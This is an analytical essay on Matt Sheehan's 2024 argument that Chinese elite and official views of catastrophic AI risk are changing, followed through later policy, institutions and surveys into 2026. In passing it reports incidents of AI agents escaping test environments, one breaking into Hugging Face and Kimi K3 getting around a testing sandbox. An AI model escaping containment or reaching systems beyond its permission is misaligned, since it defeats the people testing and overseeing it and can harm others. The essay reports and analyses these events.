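# Matt Sheehan's 2024 case that Chinese views on AI safety are changing

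## What did Sheehan claim in 2024, and on what evidence?

Matt Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, a short article published in August 2024, describes how scientists and officials in China regard the most extreme risks from artificial intelligence. Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and specialises in China's AI sector. When the article came out, some leading Western scientists had been warning for years that future AI systems could threaten humanity, but outsiders could not tell whether any influential people in China agreed. Sheehan argued that a growing number did, first among scientists and then, more tentatively, in the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

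AI safety, the field that grew out of those warnings, studies catastrophic harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. One central worry is loss of control, in which a system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. In English, the term does not cover censorship or ordinary cybersecurity. The boundary is harder to draw in Chinese, because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a runaway system, hackers, or a chatbot that criticises the Party. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the context does not make clear which is meant.

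The CCP sets the direction of policy through its Central Committee and the much smaller Politburo, and ministries and agencies turn that direction into rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology deals mainly with research, while the Cyberspace Administration of China is the internet regulator, whose main job is to control online content. Both draw on committees and think tanks with many academics.

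Sheehan states firmly that momentum on AI safety built first in China's elite technical community. He is more careful about the leadership, writing that concern "appears to be gaining some traction" in top policy circles and leaving open which risks Beijing has in mind and what it will do about them. He goes further in one sentence of his introduction, which cites "mounting evidence that China does indeed share these concerns", and the headline is bolder still. The body of the article supports the careful wording better.

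### From a 2021 paper to the 2024 Shanghai conference

The earliest substantial item is a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle intellectual tasks in general. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to an "autonomous consciousness" beyond human control. They argued that an AGI able to improve itself could soon exceed human understanding, and that if an "intelligence explosion" followed, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" unless people had prepared countermeasures. Much of this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including the "treacherous turn", the point at which a system that has obeyed people so far becomes strong enough to stop. The English title has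 "security" where a Western researcher would write "safety", because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

Sheehan cites the paper because of its last author, Gao Wen. Gao directs a major AI laboratory, sits on high-level government advisory bodies, and led a Politburo study session on AI in 2018. No other scientist had led one when Sheehan wrote; DigiChina's *Forum* covers a later session. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work as an advisory project, so it is somewhat closer to government than an ordinary journal article.

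But Gao is one of seven authors, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the text is his. The argument is also weak in places. The blog Logogram, in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, called the paper meandering and sometimes confused. For instance, the coauthors recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, but a paragraph later they say that reproducing the evolution of those values would be extremely difficult without emulating a whole brain. They also said that Chinese academics and companies were paying more attention to developing AI than to the safety of AGI. The paper is decent evidence that these ideas had reached a man with access to the Politburo, but Sheehan says it remained unclear whether the Politburo had heard them.

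Sheehan's first hint of policy movement is from September 2021, when an expert committee under the science ministry issued ethical norms for AI. One of them was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The line is less striking in the full text, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). It comes right after a list of users' rights to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it and shut it off, so the whole item could be read as consumer protection. The committee specified no enforcement or penalties. Sheehan calls the norms soft law from a single ministry, which seems right.

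He is just as wary of an older party formula, that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". He thinks the leaders meant national security and sovereign control over the technology by this. China's first binding AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required "safety/security evaluations", but regulators wanted those mainly to catch politically sensitive content.

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, discussion of AI safety in China became much more prominent. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, hosted a full-day forum on frontier AI safety with Chinese and Western scientists. Sheehan gives the most weight to the views of Andrew Yao, perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Yao returned to China in 2004, after thirty years at American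 universities, to join Tsinghua University in Beijing. Graduates of his "Yao Class" there have founded leading AI companies. He had touched on safety in talks since about 2020, and in 2023 he raised it more often and with more urgency.

That October, Yao and two other Turing laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, coauthored "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". The group warned that unchecked AI could end in mass death or human extinction, and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another coauthor was Xue Lan, a scholar whom the newsletter ChinaTalk calls China's "ultimate tech-policy guru". Xue chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, so he links the scientists' warnings to official language more directly than Yao, whose influence on policy Sheehan has to infer.

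Soon afterwards Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the first International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists agree joint statements. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines that AI development should not cross. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the year by an organisation that tracks Chinese work in the field, gives them as autonomous replication, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. A third meeting took place in Venice in September, just after Sheehan's article. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the scientists there asked for three things:

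- emergency-preparedness agreements among national safety authorities;
- a process in which developers demonstrate to their own governments that they are not crossing red lines;
- international funds for research on safety and verification.

IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, a conversation among experts who do not formally represent their governments, so a signature commits only the signer.

Logogram addresses whether such statements are sincere. It says that Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Party and that some may be posing as visionaries, but that a show for foreigners is unlikely because most of the statements it collected came from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences. That is a fair point about the speeches. It applies less to the joint papers and IDAIS statements, which have foreign coauthors and foreign readers and supply a good part of Sheehan's evidence on Yao.

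In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of China's principles for international rules, which included nearly the same sentence about human control as the 2021 norms. Sheehan treats this as a rise in official support, because the top leadership had now endorsed wording that one ministry's advisers had issued two years earlier. Official support did rise, but the sentence was no clearer about what people are supposed to keep control of. A few weeks later a Chinese vice minister attended Britain's AI Safety Summit, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks alongside the United States, the European Union and others. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Sheehan concedes that Beijing may have signed it only to keep its place in international talks on AI.

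Companies provide less of the evidence. In May 2024 Zhipu AI, a leading start-up whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines, became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge made at the Seoul summit to put safeguards on large models. Sheehan notes that China's leading AI companies had published little safety research compared with their American counterparts, and that most of the Chinese work came from universities. Concordia AI counted about seven papers a month on frontier safety from Chinese institutions in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024, but the rate was flat through 2024, which may mean interest had levelled off.

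Sheehan's last piece of evidence before the Party's own statement is the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2024, where he spoke on a panel. Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Zhou's laboratory and a group of policy advisers released a report urging governments to fund the tools of safety research as public goods. By Concordia AI's count, 15 of the 107 forums at the conference dealt with safety or governance, up from 10 of 133 the year before. None of the seven AI forums at the Zhongguancun Forum, another large state-sponsored technology event, dealt with either. Gao Wen, whose paper Sheehan begins with, told the Shanghai audience that AGI was a distant possibility.

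### How scientists reach policymakers

Chinese scientists' views can affect policy only if they reach policymakers, and Sheehan thinks these scientists have better access than their American peers. In the United States, technology executives often dominate the debate on AI policy. Chinese executives, he writes, are less eager and less able to do so, and it is academics who sit on the advisory bodies that ministries consult.

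Sheehan gives a fuller account of how Chinese AI policy is made in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), where he traced the terms and provisions of finished regulations back to the people who had supplied them. He describes a "policy funnel". A change in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, creates a problem. The outlook of Xi and the CCP determines what sort of problem it is and which answers are off limits. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over solutions, and the bureaucracies turn some of the results into rules, often after several rounds of discussion. Sheehan found little sign that Xi had micromanaged AI regulation. Xi set the overall direction, and scholars and bureaucrats did most of the work.

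In one of his examples, academics and journalists documented how algorithms pushed food delivery workers into dangerous schedules, and regulators then wrote protections for these workers into the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. Another example in the paper, which fits the later article less well, shows that companies have some influence, even if they exert it quietly. The technology company Tencent popularised the bland term "deep synthesis" as a replacement for "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it in the title of a regulation.

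A larger difficulty is that Sheehan built this model from rules on content, labour and pricing, whereas extreme risk from frontier AI is closer to national power. In *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), an interview with Alex Colville of the China Media Project, Sheehan himself said that from 2023 the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted more direct involvement in AI governance and no longer saw it mainly as public opinion management for the internet regulator to handle. In that case, influence depends less on advising ministries and more on access to a few dozen senior politicians, and outsiders can see very little of that access. When Colville asked what those politicians understand about AI, Sheehan replied that "we don't really know". He pointed to a letter in which Xi had congratulated Yao on twenty years of work in China and said he would not be surprised if Yao gave briefings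 at that level, but he described the evidence that Yao's message gets through as circumstantial.

### Reading the Third Plenum clause

The strongest evidence about the leadership is a single clause in the decision of the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting held about once every five years to set the course of economic and social policy. The July 2024 decision listed some 300 reforms to be completed by 2029, which Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, described as aspirational and abstract. It has four passages on AI, and Sheehan's reading of one shows how analysts interpret very terse party prose.

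He starts with the translation. In the official English version of the CPC Central Committee's 2024 decision, *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定*, the leaders undertake to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal version is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The difference matters because "oversight" might mean only watching, while the Chinese noun, *jianguan*, also covers regulation. Both versions use "safety" for *anquan*, which can also mean "security". Concordia AI points out that official translators had used "security" in some earlier documents. In this sentence they translated *anquan* both ways, first as "security" in "cybersecurity" and then as "safety" for AI. That choice looks deliberate, but the translators made it, and the Chinese text remains ambiguous.

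Sheehan then notes that the clause appears in the decision's section on national security, under an item on public security governance that also covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological risks. He infers from this placement that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He later told Colville that some of the explanatory documents also used terms that the Party had previously kept for large industrial accidents. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Cybersecurity is the item closest to AI safety in the same sentence, so a reader could take the clause to be about protecting AI systems from attack.

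Sheehan's firmest statement about the safety clause, made "with confidence," is that it does not refer to worries about generated content. The Central Committee dealt with generative AI in a separate section on cyberspace and public opinion, where it promised better mechanisms for developing and managing the technology. If the drafters put chatbots and their output there, he reasons, the safety clause must concern something else.

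Not everyone treated the two passages as separate. *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), from the China Media Project, linked AI safety to the management of generative AI. Two weeks before Sheehan's article appeared, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration, discussed what the decision meant for cyberspace in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua. According to Concordia AI's summary, Zhuang promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, and the dangers he named were leaks of personal data, fake information and intellectual property violations. He did not contradict Sheehan outright, because he was speaking about cyberspace, where the generative AI passage belongs. But the interview showed how easily the agency with the most experience of regulating AI could treat the new mandate as part of its existing work.

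Finally, Sheehan turns to the commentary that the Party published in the following weeks. An official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the dangers that preoccupy Western safety researchers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI found more in the Party's explanation of the clause. In a talk, *AI Policy in China*, Ng noted that it referred approvingly to the European Union's AI legislation, some American safety standards and the international safety summits, which had explicitly addressed frontier risks. An op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee, was more explicit, urging research into "frontier safety technology" and into keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable. This language is close to Western usage, but an op-ed has much less authority than a plenum decision.

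Sheehan therefore described a "mixed picture". The context of the clause suggests a concern with large-scale public dangers, and the *People's Daily* piece suggests a concern with frontier models, but the explainer describes a broad set of social problems. He concludes that the CCP was viewing AI safety in the context of mass threats and planned to act, but that the specific risks and remedies were still unclear. He had been more enthusiastic at first. In a thread that Bit Wise quotes, he called the clause the clearest indication so far that AI safety concerns had reached the top leadership, and added, "Big deal, imho." By late August he was calling it "potentially consequential". In September he told Colville there were some of the strongest indications yet that the Party elite was listening to AI safety concerns.

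### What Sheehan left open

Sheehan's reservations go beyond the plenum. He doesn't judge whether AI could threaten humanity, which scientists everywhere disagree about, and only describes what Chinese actors think. He also says that China's leaders worry about falling further behind the United States at least as much as they worry about safety. Policy advisers often repeat an old party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Sheehan expects safety work to increase alongside the push for more capable AI, and doesn't predict that China will slow down for the sake of safety. He considers binding international agreements unlikely.

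Because the words were so hard to interpret, Sheehan proposed watching how the government acted on them. The strongest signal would be a new institution comparable to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had founded in 2023 to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Rumours of a Chinese institute had circulated throughout 2024, but the government had announced nothing, and several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance. If one appeared, Sheehan wrote, its mission, leadership and bureaucratic powers would reveal a good deal about official priorities. A candidate, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has treated it as a possible channel for work on shared catastrophic risks, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* found its domestic mandate unclear.

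The other sign to look for was a rule requiring developers to test their models for frontier risks, perhaps with evaluations that Chinese laboratories had already designed. Much of the regulatory process needed for such a rule already existed. Providers of public chatbots and image generators had to register with the Cyberspace Administration, and Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. Before approving a model, regulators got access to it and checked its performance, and the developer had to run it against a bank of test questions. Those questions dealt mostly with political content, discrimination and commercial violations, though the technical document behind them mentioned deception and self-replication as long-term risks.

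## What has China said and done about frontier AI risk since then?

Chinese leaders have changed what they say about AI much more than what they require of AI companies. Neither of Sheehan's signs has fully appeared. China now has a body that it calls its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, but that body does not test models, and the published rules do not appear to require developers to check for catastrophic risks before release.

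### What Xi has said

In April 2025 Xi presided over the Politburo's second study session on AI, seven years after Gao Wen led the first. According to the official summary, Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges". He called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines.

The specialists who commented in DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* disagreed about how new this was. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to that point. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented", and that the summary spent a whole paragraph on safety instead of the usual sentence or two. But they had seen similar monitoring and emergency measures in the 2021 norms and in a recent revision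 of the national emergency plan, and they concluded that Xi had put more emphasis on China's existing position without changing its direction. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The summary did not mention large language models or AGI, and the invited speaker, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition, which are not central to the current boom.

Singer also thought Xi had borrowed the phrase "global public good" from statements like the one the IDAIS scientists issued in Venice. The phrase is weak evidence of the scientists' influence, because Chinese diplomats use similar phrases freely. When Xi spoke of "international public goods" the following year, he went on to offer developing countries training places and a weather-warning system.

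Xi was more specific in July 2026, when he attended WAIC in person for the first time. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told the conference that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and asked countries to take seriously both the "inherent" and the "secondary" risks of AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified the speech as his first known mention of loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) in connection with AI. He had used the term in January, at another Politburo session, about future technologies in general.

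*Shikong* is harder than the Party's older word "controllable" to read as political or sovereign control, and "inherent" risks may well mean flaws in the models themselves. Arcesati still doubted that China's leaders were worried about misaligned systems in the sense Western researchers mean. To her, an essay published in the Party's main theory journal on the eve of the speech suggested a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power as they come to rely on machines.

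The speech was mostly about open-source software, industrial growth, and a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Xi presented as an answer to the needs of poorer countries. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a long summary of the speech by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, kept the familiar line about human control but left out the new sentence on loss of control. The omission probably means little, since the ministry dropped the whole paragraph. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a list of quotations from an American campaign group, says Xi warned that AI "could escape human control", which is more vivid than anything he said.

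### The *Qiushi* article

The strongest statement came four months later, on 16 November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the CPC Central Committee, posted a long article on global AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan. Much of it covers familiar topics, such as deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons, and the gap between rich and poor countries. But in one sentence in the middle, the author wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that there might even be major risks that "threaten human survival".

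This is recognisably the argument that Gao Wen and his coauthors took from Bostrom in 2021, now in the Party's own journal. The translation is open to some doubt, because some Chinese readers take the term *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post on Chinese reactions to the article. Even on that reading, the author was writing about AI with goals of its own and about human survival.

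According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same post raises the possibility that readers will see the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Both can be true. An article in *Qiushi*, the CPC Central Committee's journal, doesn't order any ministry to act, and it ranks well below the Third Plenum decision. But the editors evidently didn't regard the sentence as a slip, because the journal's website repeated it word for word in a shorter piece on 27 November.

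Other writing on the website of the CPC Central Committee's journal shows that the official view was unsettled in 2026. In June, an essay by Yang Jianlei treated panic about machines replacing humans as a misconception and described AI as a tool of production without consciousness or values. The next month, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a commentator wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. The commentator also gave the AI scientist Yann LeCun's opposite opinion, and blamed the incident on American neglect of safety. The pieces from June to November are by three different authors, so they do not show that anybody changed their mind, but they do suggest that editors had become more willing to print warnings about loss of control.

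The remedies in the November article are much milder than its diagnosis. Qing Yuan asked for better technology to detect risks, for red lines, and for the monitoring and emergency systems that Xi had listed. Qing Yuan also wanted industry to keep "reasonable" room to experiment, and international cooperation to begin with less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health. The article did not suggest slowing down, even though Qing Yuan thinks human survival may be at stake. The state press does print that suggestion when it comes from a scientist. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview between a *People's Daily* commentator and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

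Senior security officials have been concerned with a more immediate danger. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, described a September article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for stronger AI security because American models with advanced hacking capabilities threatened China's critical infrastructure. He was writing about *anquan* in its other sense, as defence against a foreign power.

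### CnAISDA

Sheehan had proposed judging any Chinese safety institute by its mission, leadership and powers. The fullest account of CnAISDA is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on interviews with dozens of people and searches of Chinese media and party documents. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its Chinese name means roughly "AI development and safety research network", and "network" is accurate because its members are existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Lab and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

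CnAISDA's leadership is what a reader of Sheehan's article would have hoped for, with prominent roles for Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Singer and colleagues describe them as policy entrepreneurs who had spent years making the case for such a body and who appear sincerely worried about catastrophic risk. Documents that CnAISDA circulated in Paris proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Two months later Xi also called for early-warning systems, which may be a sign of CnAISDA's influence, although Chinese emergency planners had already used similar terms.

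The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is part of the government. It tests models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and researches how developers could show that a system is safe. CnAISDA does none of this testing itself. It mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes and others, and it also advises the government. Its leaders say they have official support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Its experts keep their posts at the member institutions, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

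Several members run their own evaluations of models. Some test for output that the government considers harmful to China's image, while others resemble Western work, such as tests of whether a model could help a user make dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests is sometimes hard to judge. By spreading the work among rival institutions, Beijing avoided choosing one of them, and also avoided giving anyone the authority to tell a developer that a model is too dangerous to release.

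In August 2026, researchers at the British institute found that Kimi K3, then the leading model of the Beijing start-up Moonshot, had got around the sandbox, the sealed environment in which they were testing it. A Chinese laboratory may have found something similar, but the public learned of it from the British institute.

### Framework 2.0 and the missing test requirement

China's regulators have written in some detail about the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2024, weeks after Sheehan's article, standards bodies working under the Cyberspace Administration released an AI Safety Governance Framework. Its drafters said they could not rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. They issued version 2.0 a year later, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses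 the changes.

The drafters warned that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. They advised developers to keep sensitive material in these fields out of training data. Sheehan and Singer thought this was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed admission that training a modern model gives it knowledge with military uses.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, were discussed authoritatively as a source of risk for the first time. A flaw in one of these models can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. The subject is awkward for Beijing because Chinese companies lead the world in releasing such models and the government has encouraged them. The proposed remedy is little more than better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found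 unsatisfying.

The passage on loss of control is more developed. It now describes a system that makes a sudden leap in intelligence, then begins to gather resources and seek power. The document calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website said that a new principle in the document was meant to prevent risks to human survival. The warning in *Qiushi* was therefore already familiar to Chinese officials, though it was new in a journal written for the whole Party.

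Version 2.0 is not law. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They have some grounds for this. Four months after the first version, the main standards committee had a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and within another nine months some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. But labelling has long concerned the censors, and the framework lists nearly thirty risks without requiring officials to address the catastrophic ones first.

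Later measures have gone partly in that direction. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" among the risks. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that version 3.0 of the framework followed in September and extended oversight to agents and open-source models. But the enforcement it describes targeted apps that had broken the labelling rules. In July a state-led group began work on a safety benchmark for large models. The concerns mentioned in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) were data leaks and hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents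 as fact.

More than two years after Sheehan made his case, China appears to have no published, binding rule requiring developers to test for catastrophic risk before release, which he had wanted to see. The Reuters report in The Straits Times on China's preparations for loss of control mentioned no such rule. It described outside safety assessments that developers may choose to commission. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina in July that China "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the large general models on which other products run. Regulators may still check for catastrophic risks, since they already examine public chatbots before approving them and could add questions about weapons or self-replication without announcing it.

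China may introduce more AI rules. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of capabilities before release. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report that regulators were also considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Arcesati could not tell whether the aim was safety or keeping know-how from leaking abroad, and the two aims would lead to very different rules.

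### What companies have done

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, to give staff responsibility for safety, and to be more open about what their models can and cannot do. The pledge was voluntary, like the similar one Zhipu had joined in Seoul.

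Chinese AI companies have published few safety test results since then. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports findings by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm that looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. The firm found model-specific safety results for 31 models, and developers had published those results by launch day for only nine. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The count goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests, so it may make recent practice look worse than it is. Companies may also test in private. When Sheehan wrote in 2024 that Chinese companies published little safety work, he meant research, not test results. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the companies have become much more open.

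### Confidence and control

Singer and Sheehan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that China's leaders loosen their control of the AI industry when they feel technologically weak, so that it can grow, and tighten it when they feel strong. From 2017 to early 2020, they spent heavily on AI and regulated it very little. Then, with the economy recovering and Chinese companies dominating facial recognition, they cracked down on technology firms and wrote the first binding rules on algorithms. ChatGPT ended that confidence in late 2022, just as economic growth was collapsing. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration proposed requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which was practically impossible. By July, after scholars and companies objected, it had softened the rule.

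The success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 restored Chinese leaders' confidence, but it did not revive the economy. Singer and Sheehan point out that confidence and the economy had not moved in opposite directions since 2017, and they are reluctant to predict what Beijing will do.

Lu's account of the 2026 speech fits this pattern. She wrote in DigiChina that decision-makers saw the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. If she is right, the shift depends partly on China's position in the AI race. A new American lead, or tighter chip controls, could persuade Beijing that burdening its developers is too risky.

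But the theory does not explain everything Sheehan noticed. The Third Plenum clause and the first safety framework both date from 2024, so concern about safety grew even while Beijing thought it was behind and was generally relaxing its rules. In those years the leaders held off on costly regulation, which would include a requirement to test frontier models before release. Official warnings about loss of control could therefore continue through another change of mood, but a testing rule would be among the first things postponed. A confident Beijing might not choose such a rule either, since the last time it tightened control over AI, it was mainly concerned with what people could read and watch.

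## Why do skeptics doubt the claim, and how well do the replies hold?

Most people who doubt that China takes catastrophic AI risk seriously based their doubts on opinion polls, officials' own writing, or Beijing's reaction to American proposals for a slowdown, and were not responding to Sheehan. Alex Colville came closest to a direct response, in the questions he asked Sheehan in a 2024 interview. Much of what the skeptics say contradicts the headline of Sheehan's article more than its text.

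Chinese speeches, papers and party documents since 2021 discuss the risks of AI, so the objection that China isn't having this conversation is easy to dismiss. Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank, raised it at a congressional hearing in 2025, saying he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China. Logogram, which quotes him, finds that assumption silly. More careful skeptics accept that the conversation exists but doubt that it reveals much about what Beijing fears or will do.

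### Talk for foreigners

A government might join safety forums without fearing AI at all, because staying away would leave other countries to write the rules. Sheehan conceded as much about the Bletchley Declaration. Beijing certainly cares about exclusion. When the head of an American AI company proposed a global slowdown in September 2026, Chinese state newspapers treated the plan as a disguised attempt to shut China out of international AI governance, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*

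CnAISDA fits this suspicion fairly well. Singer, Elmgren and Guest, who also wrote the longest study of CnAISDA, asked whether it was "mostly talk" in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers. In 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Many observers had read the Third Plenum clause as a hint that China would create an institute to test models at home, but CnAISDA does not do this. At WAIC that July, companies renewed their safety pledges under CnAISDA's name and added slightly more about frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not join them. None of the Chinese companies that signed the earlier Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy in other countries too.

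The best evidence against "mostly talk" comes from CnAISDA's members. During the same conference, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a detailed process for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The lab used the British institute's evaluation software, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of the American company Anthropic, remarked that its methods and choice of risks were close to Western ones. Chinese researchers had previously done little work on some of these risks, such as models that deceive or that help with biological or nuclear weapons. An institution that wanted only a seat at international meetings would not need to do this work, although publishing it at China's biggest AI conference did bring foreign attention.

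Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks and keeps the results to itself. If so, the testing is not for show, since the company gets no public credit for it.

Diplomacy probably explains Bletchley and a good part of CnAISDA, but it is a much weaker explanation for material that Chinese writers addressed to other Chinese people, such as the speeches Logogram collected and the *Qiushi* warning about human survival. The *Qiushi* article is an imperfect counterexample, because the journal posted it three days before Xi met President Trump at the Shenzhen summit that jacquesthibs describes. But preparing for a summit didn't require warning Party members about an intelligence explosion.

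### Students, the public and vague scientists

Sheehan's evidence comes from a small number of eminent people, whose views may be unusual. The best data on whether other highly educated Chinese people shared their worries in 2024 come from Corvino and Li's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), which appeared in the same month as Sheehan's article but was not a response to it.

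An April 2024 survey covered 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. Respondents came from online platforms that only current students can use. Each received between 3 and 20 yuan through the messaging app WeChat, which also kept people from answering twice from one account.

| Statement or question | Agree (%) | Neutral or unsure (%) | Disagree (%) |
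|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.7 | 13.6 | 60.7 |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35.2 | 21 | 43.3 |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 17.5 | 32.6 |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3 | 19.0 | 63.7 |

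The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that fear of AI is widespread among China's elite. The students also ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But Americans also ranked AI last in a similar poll by the research group Rethink Priorities. And when Corvino and Li asked only about the dangers of AI, existential risk drew the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

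Although the students were an optimistic group, more than a third of them supported a pause. Support was higher in American polls from 2023, at between 51 and 61 percent.

Corvino and Li warn against applying their results to China as a whole. They also worry that students who had shared their WeChat IDs might have given politically safe answers, especially about regulation and cooperation with the United States, where the majority agreed with the government. The results are also dated by now, since the students answered more than two years before the break-in at Hugging Face.

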